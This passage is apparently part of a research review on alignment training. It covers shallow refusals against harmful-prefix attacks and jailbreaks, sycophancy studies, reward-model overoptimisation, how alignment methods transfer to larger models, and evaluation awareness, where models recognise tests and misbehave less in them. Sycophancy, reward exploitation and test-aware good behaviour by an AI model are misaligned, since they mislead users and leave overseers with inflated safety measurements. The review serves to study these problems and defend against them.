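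Ordinary training does little to change the second factor. People who write example answers for SFT don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the later harmful text that would be penalized. Training therefore gave less protection against harmful text further into the answer, and a model that had started to comply was much more likely to continue.

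### Teaching a model to stop partway

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, and trained the model on them. During training, the refusal came at the start half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text the other half. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own original answers.

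The only model tested was the safety-trained Llama 2 7B. When an answer already contained 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text, the original model continued harmfully in 42–57% of cases and the retrained one in 3–5%. After retraining, the success rates of two other kinds of attack on the same requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Forty tokens is only two or three sentences and well within the 100 tokens that the training covered, so the results don't show that a model would stop a harmful answer after several paragraphs.

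Training models to abstain on trivia questions had a similar weakness, because the fixed reply they learn doesn't fit inside a paragraph. Safety recovery examples, like LoGU's training texts, put the desired behaviour in the middle of an answer, where the model would otherwise not learn it.

Later work suggests that the order of training matters too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly ordinary DPO and a version that trains in stages suppress the tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, suppression between token positions 20 and 100 averaged 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training.

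In the middle of an answer, a model may also have some information about harm but not act on it, as with uncertainty in biographies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines activations partway through harmful answers. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave only a weak signal of harm. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activations at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation improved as the answer got longer.

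Refusals that depend on a few tokens are also easier to lose in later training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama to summarise conversations, a harmless task, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. A training objective that penalised changes to the first five tokens more strongly than changes to later ones kept the share at 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Without this penalty, the same training raised Gemma's share only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

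### Refusals in models that reason first

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, so the answer may start only after thousands of tokens. A habit of opening with "I cannot" might not take effect until the answer starts, and by then the trace may already contain harmful detail. Evaluators therefore need to score the trace and the answer separately. If the trace gives dangerous instructions and the answer refuses, a test of the answer alone would count the reply as safe, even though anyone who can read the trace has the instructions.

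*SafeChain* (2025) found that long reasoning doesn't necessarily make models safer on StrongReject and WildJailbreak, two sets of harmful requests, even though reasoning could give a model time to work out what a disguised request is really for. It also introduced safety examples for training reasoning models without weakening their reasoning. These worked better than existing safety datasets on versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The evaluation covered single requests in English, not longer conversations.

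Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, trains a model's reasoning directly, using examples that work through written safety rules before complying or refusing. In principle, this should protect more of the reply than a short refusal does, because the decision depends on the content of the request instead of a memorised opening. The protection could still be shallow in a different way if the model learns to recite the rules in its reasoning trace and its answer depends on only a few words of that trace.

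For a fair comparison, researchers would train two copies of one reasoning model on the same harmful requests, one with short refusals and the other with reasoned ones. They could then start some traces with harmful reasoning, as Qi and colleagues did with answers, and see which copy recovers more often. Datasets can differ in their requests as well as in the form of their refusals, so SafeChain's advantage over other datasets doesn't settle which form works better.

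### Facts, advice and repeated pressure

Sycophancy can appear in a single reply or develop over a conversation. In the simplest test, the user asks one factual question and includes a wrong guess. In dialogue tests, the model answers first and the user then objects, sometimes several times. Requests for open-ended advice may have no correct answer for the model to abandon.

Sycophancy is hardest to test for in advice. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, for example if it praises a plan without challenging a flawed assumption. They count a reply as sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the reply moved towards it, and this made the reply less sound. The last condition separates flattery from ordinary sympathy, but someone has to judge it for each reply. So far they have tried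 the rule on only 48 examples. Most research on training uses questions with fixed answers, which leaves this form of sycophancy largely untested.

For factual questions, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate two reasons why a model might change its answer. Let $a$ be the correct answer and $b$ the wrong one that the user suggests. The model's margin for the truth is

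$$S = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

The user's claim lowers this margin, and the model switches to the wrong answer if the drop is larger than the original margin. A model that gives the correct answer 90% probability and the wrong one 10% has a margin of 2.2. If the claim lowers the margin by 3, to −0.8, the probability of the correct answer falls to 31%. A model that starts at 99% has a margin of 4.6, and the same drop leaves it at 83%. The second model looks less sycophantic, although the claim lowered both margins by the same amount.

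De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models on questions with two options. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same questions. Nearly all of this drop came from larger margins between the two options. Instruction tuning did not clearly change how far a claim moved a model's margin relative to the spread of that model's margins.

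RLCR and similar methods, which train models to express honest confidence, lower a model's confidence when it is too high. De Marez and colleagues point out that this might also make correct answers easier to overturn under social pressure. Tests of accuracy or calibration that don't include such pressure would miss the effect. Whether it happens may depend on whether the training changes only the confidence a model states or also the probabilities it gives to its answers.

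### Does a one-turn test predict behaviour in dialogue?

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. The paper added the sentence "I think the answer is X" either to the question or in a reply to the model's answer. When X was a wrong option, the models with alignment training switched to it on 12–52% of the questions they had answered correctly if the sentence came with the question, and on 61–100% if it came as a reply.

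The behaviour also appeared at different stages of training in the two situations. Base models already followed claims that came with the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every version with alignment training gave up its answers more often than its base model. Even on the fifth of questions where they had been most certain, the finished assistants gave up 6–52% of their correct answers.

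A method that reduces sycophancy in one-turn questions may therefore fail to reduce the behaviour that alignment training added. It could even improve one-turn test results just by making the model more certain, although certainty gave most of these assistants little protection once the user named another answer. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception. It changed its answer on nearly all the questions where it had been least certain but only about a quarter of those where it had been most certain, so alignment training doesn't inevitably make a model give in to any objection.

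Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reach a different conclusion about when models learn to give in. In most of the 30 lines of models they studied, giving in was already common before alignment training, which then increased or reduced it by a median of 11 points. They tested 741 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) with questions about whether someone's action was morally wrong, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They supplied the model's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark.

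The supplied verdicts may explain some of the difference, because a model may be less likely to defend an answer it didn't choose. Newer base models were also trained on more instructions and conversations. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of changing a verdict when the user disagreed rose from 24% to 59% soon after such data was added late in pretraining. Yao and colleagues tested older models, so "base model" may mean something different in the two studies.

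Huang and Cai also found that two models can give in equally often but on different questions. They predicted which questions would sway the finished Tülu 3 8B, starting from its behaviour without pressure. Adding data from its own checkpoint after DPO removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while adding data from a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. A developer who finds which questions sway one model therefore can't assume that the same questions will sway another model built on the same base.

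### Do larger models flatter more?

Early studies suggested that larger models are more sycophantic. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that further training on human preferences neither increased nor removed this tendency. Work on Google's PaLM models in 2023 also found that agreement grew with size. But Yao and colleagues recount that a test of OpenAI's base models the same year found little or no sycophancy.

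On factual questions, by contrast, De Marez and colleagues found that larger assistants flipped their answers less often, among models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. This held even on questions where the models had similar margins relative to their own range. The flip rate of base models hardly changed with size, although larger ones favoured the correct answer more strongly.

The effect of instruction tuning also varied with model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their tuned versions, using the type of pressure that affected each model most. The tuned version was more resistant in 17 pairs and less resistant in six. Five of those six pairs had models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the sixth was Qwen3 14B. A developer who tested only small models could conclude that ordinary alignment training increases factual sycophancy, although it reduced it for most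 larger models in this study.

The conflict with the early studies may come from the difference between opinions and facts. A larger model has usually learned more facts, so it favors correct answers by a larger margin and is harder to sway from them. That doesn't help with political opinions, where there may be no correct answer, and a larger model may also be better at inferring what the user believes.

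A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, fits this explanation. They analyse reinforcement learning against a reward model built from people's preferences (RLHF). Let $p$ be the chance that the base model agrees with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the training, this chance changes by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

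where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights that training gives to answers that agree and answers that correct the user. If agreeable answers get twice the weight, a base model that agrees 20% of the time ends up agreeing 33% of the time, but one that agrees 1% of the time rises only to about 2%. A biased reward therefore does the most damage where the model is unsure. Larger models are less often unsure about facts, but they may be just as divided on matters of opinion.

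Factors other than size also affect sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two frontier Anthropic models on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%.

### Training against sycophancy without an answer key

Most training against sycophancy needs to know the correct answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, replaced them with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research. The model answers a true/false question 64 times after the user has stated an opinion. Each reply also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward for reply $i$ is

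$$r_i = \log\frac{\text{share of replies that give answer } i}{\text{predicted share for answer } i} - D_{\text{KL}}(\text{actual shares} \,\|\, \text{reply } i\text{'s prediction})$$

where the predicted share is a geometric average over all the replies. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than the replies predicted, and the second penalises a poor prediction, using the same KL divergence as before. Suppose the user says a false claim is true, and every reply predicts 55% "true" and 45% "false". If 60% of the replies in fact say "false", they earn $\log(0.60/0.45) \approx 0.29$ from the first term, while those that agree with the user earn $\log(0.40/0.55) \approx -0.32$. GRPO then makes the answer "false" more likely.

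Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and in a large enough group, honest replies receive a higher average reward than sycophantic ones. "Honest" here means reporting the model's own belief, so if that belief is wrong, the reward can preserve the error.

They trained on 800 true/false questions, chose the best checkpoint with 100 more and tested on another 100. They measured sycophancy by how often the answer changed when the user's opinion was added. For SmolLM3-3B, this rate fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Before training, the model's final line had often contradicted the conclusion of its written reasoning, so some of its sycophancy appeared only in the last step.

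The researchers also trained separate copies of the models on five-turn dialogues in which the user keeps pushing back. The table gives the change after training for five models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after a correction for all 166 tests in the study. Across the whole study, 77 results remained significant.

| Model | Answer changes, ordinary prompt | Answer changes, prompt used in training | Turns before first change, in dialogue |
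|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19.0 points* | −18.5 points* | +0.79* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 | −9.5 | +0.28 |
| Phi-3 mini | −9.2 | −12.3* | +1.04* |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.0 | −3.5 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 | −1.0 | +0.62* |

The first two columns test transfer between prompts. The training prompt always required a prediction as well as an answer, while the ordinary prompt required only the answer. SmolLM3 improved equally under both prompts, but Phi-3's improvement was significant only under the training prompt. Some of the gain under that prompt came from replies following the required format more often.

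Even this small change of prompt can stop a method from working. For comparison, Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3 with pinpoint tuning, which adjusts only the attention heads that seem responsible for sycophancy. Answer changes fell to 3% under the prompt used in training. Under the other prompt they fell only from about 27% to 19%, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy there dropped by 12 points when the question included the user's opinion and by 15 points when it didn't. Simple SFT on correct answers to questions that included users' opinions cut answer changes to 1% and 2% under the two prompts. The Truth Serum method needed more than 80 times as much computation.

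The same reward also worked when the researchers trained new copies of the models on dialogues, so the method carries over to that format. The results don't show whether a model trained on single questions resists repeated pressure. The two formats also differed in which models improved. Gemma, for example, improved in dialogue but not on single questions. However, Qwen3 and some of the other models had little sycophancy to remove in the true/false test.

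Several details make these results less certain. The test had 100 questions, so a change of three points is about three answers, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also chose Phi-3's true/false checkpoint by hand, using the correct answers, because the automatic rule had picked a version that gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion. In dialogue, a model could do well on two of the three kinds of question by never changing its answer. The third kind, about false premises, guards against this, but every reply was a choice between two options. The obvious next experiment is to test the true/false copies on the dialogues without more training.

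### Ignoring a cue without ignoring the evidence

Consistency training is a more general approach that teaches a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model answers a prompt without the cue, then learns to give the same answer when the cue is present. Activation consistency training instead teaches the model to have similar internal activations with and without the cue.

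The output version protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The activation version barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests. Because the training answers come from the model itself, developers can regenerate them whenever the model changes and easily repeat the method on a larger model or on longer answers.

For reasoning models, the target could include both the trace and the answer. This would discourage a model from inventing reasons for the answer the user wants, but it could also teach the model not to mention in its trace a cue that still affects its answer. Researchers could test for broader transfer by training against one cue, such as a user's guess, and testing on others, such as an expert's claim or an objection raised after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that transfer to objections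 would be hardest, because following a claim in the question and giving in to an objection seem to develop separately.

But a user's claim is sometimes relevant. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that models which resisted users also tended to resist more trustworthy sources. When a suggestion came from an expert, a textbook or a similarly trustworthy source, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 also missed correct answers by resisting suggestions.

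Telling models not to be sycophantic and steering the open models against sycophancy had a similar side effect. Shapira and colleagues found that the more an intervention reduced agreement with users, the more it tended to reduce agreement with trustworthy sources, with a correlation of about 0.9. They didn't test consistency training, but it carries the same risk if all its examples teach the model to ignore the user's claim. Developers could add examples in which the user offers good evidence and the model should change its mind, then test both behaviours in long conversations.

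## Do alignment methods developed on small models work on larger ones?

When a developer repeats a training method on a larger model, training may become unstable and collapse. It may finish but give worse results than a method that looked worse on the small model. Or the method may still be the best available but change the larger model's behaviour much more or much less than it changed the small model's. Most studies test for only one of these outcomes.

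### Rankings differ between models of the same size

Sinha and colleagues compared six preference methods, which train a model on judgements about which answers are better. They started from publicly released assistants, and they list one group of settings per method and report no search for better ones. The table shows how each method changed the average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10. PPO is the older reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplified, and SimPO is a version of DPO without a reference model.

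| Method | Learning rate (millionths) | SmolLM3-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5 | −0.14 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| KTO | 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| GRPO | 1 | −0.15 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| PPO | 3 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| ORPO | 5 | −0.14 | −4.21 | −1.94 |

ORPO badly damaged Llama and Qwen, but it was run at ten times DPO's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. ORPO also has no reference model to keep the trained model close to its starting point, but neither does SimPO, which caused no collapse at the lower rate. The learning rate is therefore probably the main cause, though it can't be the whole explanation, because SmolLM3 lost only 0.14 points at the same high rate. Running ORPO at DPO's learning rate would show how much of the damage comes from the method itself.

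The other five methods also rank differently on each model. SimPO was the best of them on Llama and the worst on SmolLM3. But each average comes from only 80 replies, so the order of these five may be mostly noise. If scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the standard error is $2.5/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.28$, which is about as large as the biggest of these changes.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found much larger differences. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B on one kind of text and tested them on another. In one experiment, the models learned from people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then summarised news articles. GPT-5-nano judged how often a model's summary was better than one written by a person.

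Llama models trained only on Reddit data won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts with DPO and 62.6% with GRPO. On news articles, they won 58.1% with DPO and 58.8% with GRPO. Testing only on Reddit posts would have shown DPO 27 points ahead, although it had no advantage on news.

The effect of DPO also depended on the model. In a safety experiment, Karouzos and colleagues first used SFT to train OLMo on a larger model's answers. After this, 95.6% of OLMo's replies to prompts about violence were safe. Adding DPO, with the larger model's answers as the preferred ones, cut this to 63.1%. Llama stayed above 95% after the same procedure, and OLMo stayed above 95% with KTO and ORPO.

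The best method can therefore change when a developer switches to another model family of roughly the same size. To show that size changes the ranking of methods, researchers would need to test several families at each size and tune each method separately.

### The size of the reward model matters too

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), both the model being trained and the reward model can vary in size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied both sizes. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements, and then optimised a language model to score highly on one of these smaller models.

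The score from the small reward model kept rising, but the score from the stand-in for people eventually fell. This is over-optimisation: the language model increasingly exploits the small reward model's mistakes. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The gain in the stand-in's score followed one of two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

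The first formula applies when a developer samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward (best-of-$n$), and the second applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how useful the reward is at first and how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ for reinforcement learning.

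Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for a small reward model. The best-of-$n$ gain peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and falls back to zero at $d = 10$. If a larger reward model halves $\beta$, the gain peaks at 5 when $d = 10$. A developer who still stopped at $d = 5$ with the larger model would gain only 3.75, and one who used $d = 10$ with the small model would gain nothing. Gao and colleagues found that the constants changed smoothly with reward model size, so developers can predict the right amount of optimisation for each size instead of copying it from another.

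They also held the reward model fixed and compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, but it didn't over-optimise more. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou et al., 2024) also found that larger models benefited less from RLHF with a fixed reward model. One likely reason is that a larger model's answers are better to begin with, which leaves less room to improve them with the same reward model. A smaller gain with a larger model is therefore not evidence that the method has stopped working.

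### Does post-training harm calibration less in larger models?

Calibration is one of the few properties that researchers have measured before and after post-training at several sizes within a model family. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base models with the assistants that Google and Alibaba built from them on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The last column gives the assistant's estimated average confidence, calculated as for CALIBER's models by adding its calibration error to its accuracy.

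| Model | Base accuracy | Base calibration error | Assistant accuracy | Assistant calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 7% | 14.2% | 66% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 2% | 29.8% | 64% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 2% | 39.8% | 53% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 4% | 47.8% | 48% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 6% | 28.1% | 33% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 4% | 32.8% | 47% | 80% |
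| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 6% | 43.1% | 45% | 88% |

Post-training greatly increased calibration error at every size while barely changing accuracy. Among the Gemma assistants, the error falls as the models get larger, but only because accuracy rises faster than implied confidence, which rises from 80% to 96%. The smaller error therefore doesn't show that larger models keep more of their calibration. Among the Qwen assistants, confidence rises by 27 points between the smallest and largest models and accuracy by only 15, so the error grows.

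The companies may have used different training data or settings at different sizes, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. They do show that the problem isn't confined to very small models.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to merge the two versions of a model by averaging their weights. In its simplest form, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{assistant}}$$

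where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Their main results use a variant that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. On GPQA, the Llama 3.1 8B assistant had an accuracy of 29.1% and a calibration error of 32.0%. A merged version with $\lambda = 0.7$ reached 33.0% accuracy and an error of 6.5%.

Merging worked better on larger models. On MMLU-Pro, the best merge beat the assistant by more than 4 points for the 12B and 27B Gemma models, but only barely for the smaller ones. Results also varied more erratically with $\lambda$ for small models, while values of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked well for large ones. Choosing the best merge by test score exaggerates the gains somewhat, but it does so at every size.

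A developer who tried merging only on a 1-billion-parameter model might therefore have abandoned a method that works well at 27 billion. Luo and colleagues' calibration-aware SFT also worked better on a larger model. However, merging undoes part of the safety training along with the overconfidence. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity increased as the merged model moved closer to the base model.

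### Why mixture-of-experts models can make training unstable

The models in these comparisons are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts instead. Their layers contain many networks, called experts, and a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

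This design can disrupt GRPO because of the way GRPO reuses data. The model writes a large batch of responses, and the training software makes several updates from that batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly older version of the model. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by its importance ratio:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

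It also clips the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.27, so that tokens whose probabilities have already changed a lot don't drive further changes. In a dense model, a small update might raise a token's probability from 50% to 52%, a ratio of 1.04. In a mixture-of-experts model, the same update can change the router's scores enough to send the token to different experts, which are separate parts of the network. Its probability might then fall to 10%, a ratio of 0.2.

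*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that each update to Qwen3-30B-A3B changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response. Clipping protects training only partly, because it doesn't cap the ratio of new to old token probabilities when a response has a negative advantage. Without a further fix, GRPO training didn't converge normally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a plain GRPO run on a mixture-of-experts model collapsed at step 10.

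An earlier fix by the same team at Alibaba, routing replay, records which experts the old model used and makes the new model use the same ones when computing the ratio. This takes extra memory and communication, and can limit what the model learns. The team's newer method, GSPO, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response of $T$ tokens:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log w_t\right)$$

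Every token in the response then gets the same weight, just as the reward applies to the whole response. Suppose 100 tokens in a 1,000-token response switch experts, and 50 of them double in probability while the other 50 halve. GRPO would compute 100 ratios far from 1, but their logarithms cancel, so GSPO's ratio stays at 1.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests on maths and programming, GSPO trained stably without routing replay and improved faster than GRPO. They used it to train the Qwen3 models released in 2025. They didn't test it on honesty or refusals, although GRPO's instability comes from how it weights tokens, not from what the reward measures.

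Later papers disagree about how well the averaging protects training. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that it smooths out the effect of expert switches even when 10% of tokens are affected. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) warns that a few extreme tokens may still dominate. Both can be right, partly because the clipping range is so narrow. If one token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1,000 times less likely, GSPO's ratio falls only to 0.993. But Zheng and colleagues clipped ratios below 0.9997, so this one token would move the ratio more than 20 times as far from 1 as the limit allows. If the response had a negative advantage, training would then ignore the whole response.

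Developers who move GSPO between short and long answers may also need to reset its clipping range, even though the formula already divides by length. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. GSPO's ratio would typically differ from 1 by about 0.02 for a five-token answer and by 0.0007 for a 5,000-token reasoning trace. A range that suits the trace would be far too narrow for the short answer.

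Routing replay can still be useful. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different numbers, which can change which experts process a token even before any update. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), which studies training on responses from older versions of the model, GSPO benefited most from adding replay. It scored 34.00 when the responses were one update behind and 33.13 when they were eight behind. However, *Relax* (2026) reports that replay reduced the mismatch between the two programs by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B but did not change how the reward rose. How much replay helps seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

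Replay forces the model to reuse old routes, which can leave the router out of date. To address this, *PR2* (2026) trains a small predictor of how the routes will change and replays the predicted routes. *Router Drift Control* (2026) instead uses the current routes and discards responses whose routes have changed too much.

If a method works on a dense 8-billion-parameter model but training collapses on a large mixture-of-experts model, the alignment reward may still be sound. Before rejecting the method, a developer should try a more stable training algorithm or test the method on a dense model similar in size to the mixture-of-experts model.

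### Moving methods from small models to larger ones

The broadest test of transfer to larger models comes from research done largely by AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor and couldn't use text from stronger models as training data.

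Chen and colleagues measured progress by the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

This avoids the transfer ratio's problem with different baselines. In the earlier example of hallucination rates, where the ratio was only 0.2, the small model closed 50% of the gap and the larger one 60%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across three to five tests, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. Searching with only one test didn't produce methods that generalised.

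For each problem, the researchers then chose one of the leading methods and ran it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gain on a test the agents had never seen persisted for all ten problems. In audits with one, three and five turns of conversation, the methods also did better than no training on almost all problems at both model sizes.

These results are good evidence that the method still works after a modest increase in model size. The researchers used the unseen test to choose between methods on the small models, which makes the small-model results look better than they should, but running the chosen method on a larger model was a new trial. They did not use the conversation audits to choose the method.

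The agents' methods may also be easier than most to apply to larger models. About 74% of them used the model's own text in training, so developers can generate new examples from the larger model instead of reusing ones that fit the small model's knowledge. Cheng and colleagues' abstention experiments showed that training can go badly when the examples reflect another model's knowledge.

But a model 4.7 times larger than one with at most 7 billion parameters has at most about 33 billion. Chen and colleagues also ran only the chosen method on each larger model, so the results don't show whether it was still the best one. When they worked with a 72-billion-parameter model, they started a new search on it, which took a week. They didn't test whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a production model would also go through.

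### A test on a production model

Anthropic has reported one direct attempt to move a method from small open models into production training, and it produced no clear improvement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The measure was

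$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days.

Another of the agents' methods had scored 0.78, and the researchers then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was too little to distinguish from noise.

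This method corrects the weak model's labels by combining them with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the weak model is right 70% of the time and prefers reply B. If the strong model was 90% sure that reply A was better, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

so the method changes the label to A. If the strong model was only 52% sure, the same calculation gives 0.32 and the label stays B. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out its opinion well, because they only asked it to choose A or B in a single token and didn't let it reason first.

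The method had come to depend on the strong model having clear preferences, which was true of the 4-billion-parameter model and its test data. A similar problem had already appeared on a smaller scale. When the researchers moved two methods from chat to maths and programming, one worked on both, but the other worked only on maths because it relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much worse for programming. Developers can check for this kind of dependence with little effort by measuring the signal a method relies on in the larger model before training.

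In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues got much closer to production results by testing candidate training data on the production model itself. Claude Sonnet 5 designed the data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, produced a model that scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model.

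The search took place on the large model, so this is not a case of a small-model method transferring. The comparison also favours the search, which was optimised against the same audit used to measure its success, while Anthropic's full training has to cover many other kinds of behaviour. Even so, searching again on the larger model seems to be a practical alternative when a single trial takes little compute.

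### When larger models recognise a test

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break this assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of situations that it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the measured rate is

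$$\text{measured rate} = (1-a)\,m$$

A small model that recognises no tests and a large one that recognises 60% of them, and behaves well on those, could both misbehave 20% of the time in real use. The tests would show misbehaviour rates of 20% for the small model and 8% for the large one, and a developer might conclude that the training had worked better on the large model.

Training can also change how often a model recognises tests (its evaluation awareness). Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If training raises recognition from 20% to 60% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour halves from 24% to 12%, even though behaviour in real use hasn't improved. In their searches on larger open models and on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness. They didn't apply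 this check in their main experiments on small models.

Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested grows with their size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used linear probes on 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, to distinguish test situations from ordinary use. The probes' success increased with model size roughly as a power law.

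A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information affects the model's behavior. Larger models may also represent many differences between texts more clearly, including ones unrelated to testing. Probing the same models for an unrelated difference, such as formal versus informal prompts, would show whether evaluation awareness grows faster with model size than the representation of other differences.

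Steering is a more direct check. Researchers could weaken the direction the probe finds and rerun the alignment tests at each model size, with random directions as a control. If misbehaviour rises in the larger model but not the smaller one, part of the larger model's apparent improvement came from recognising the tests.

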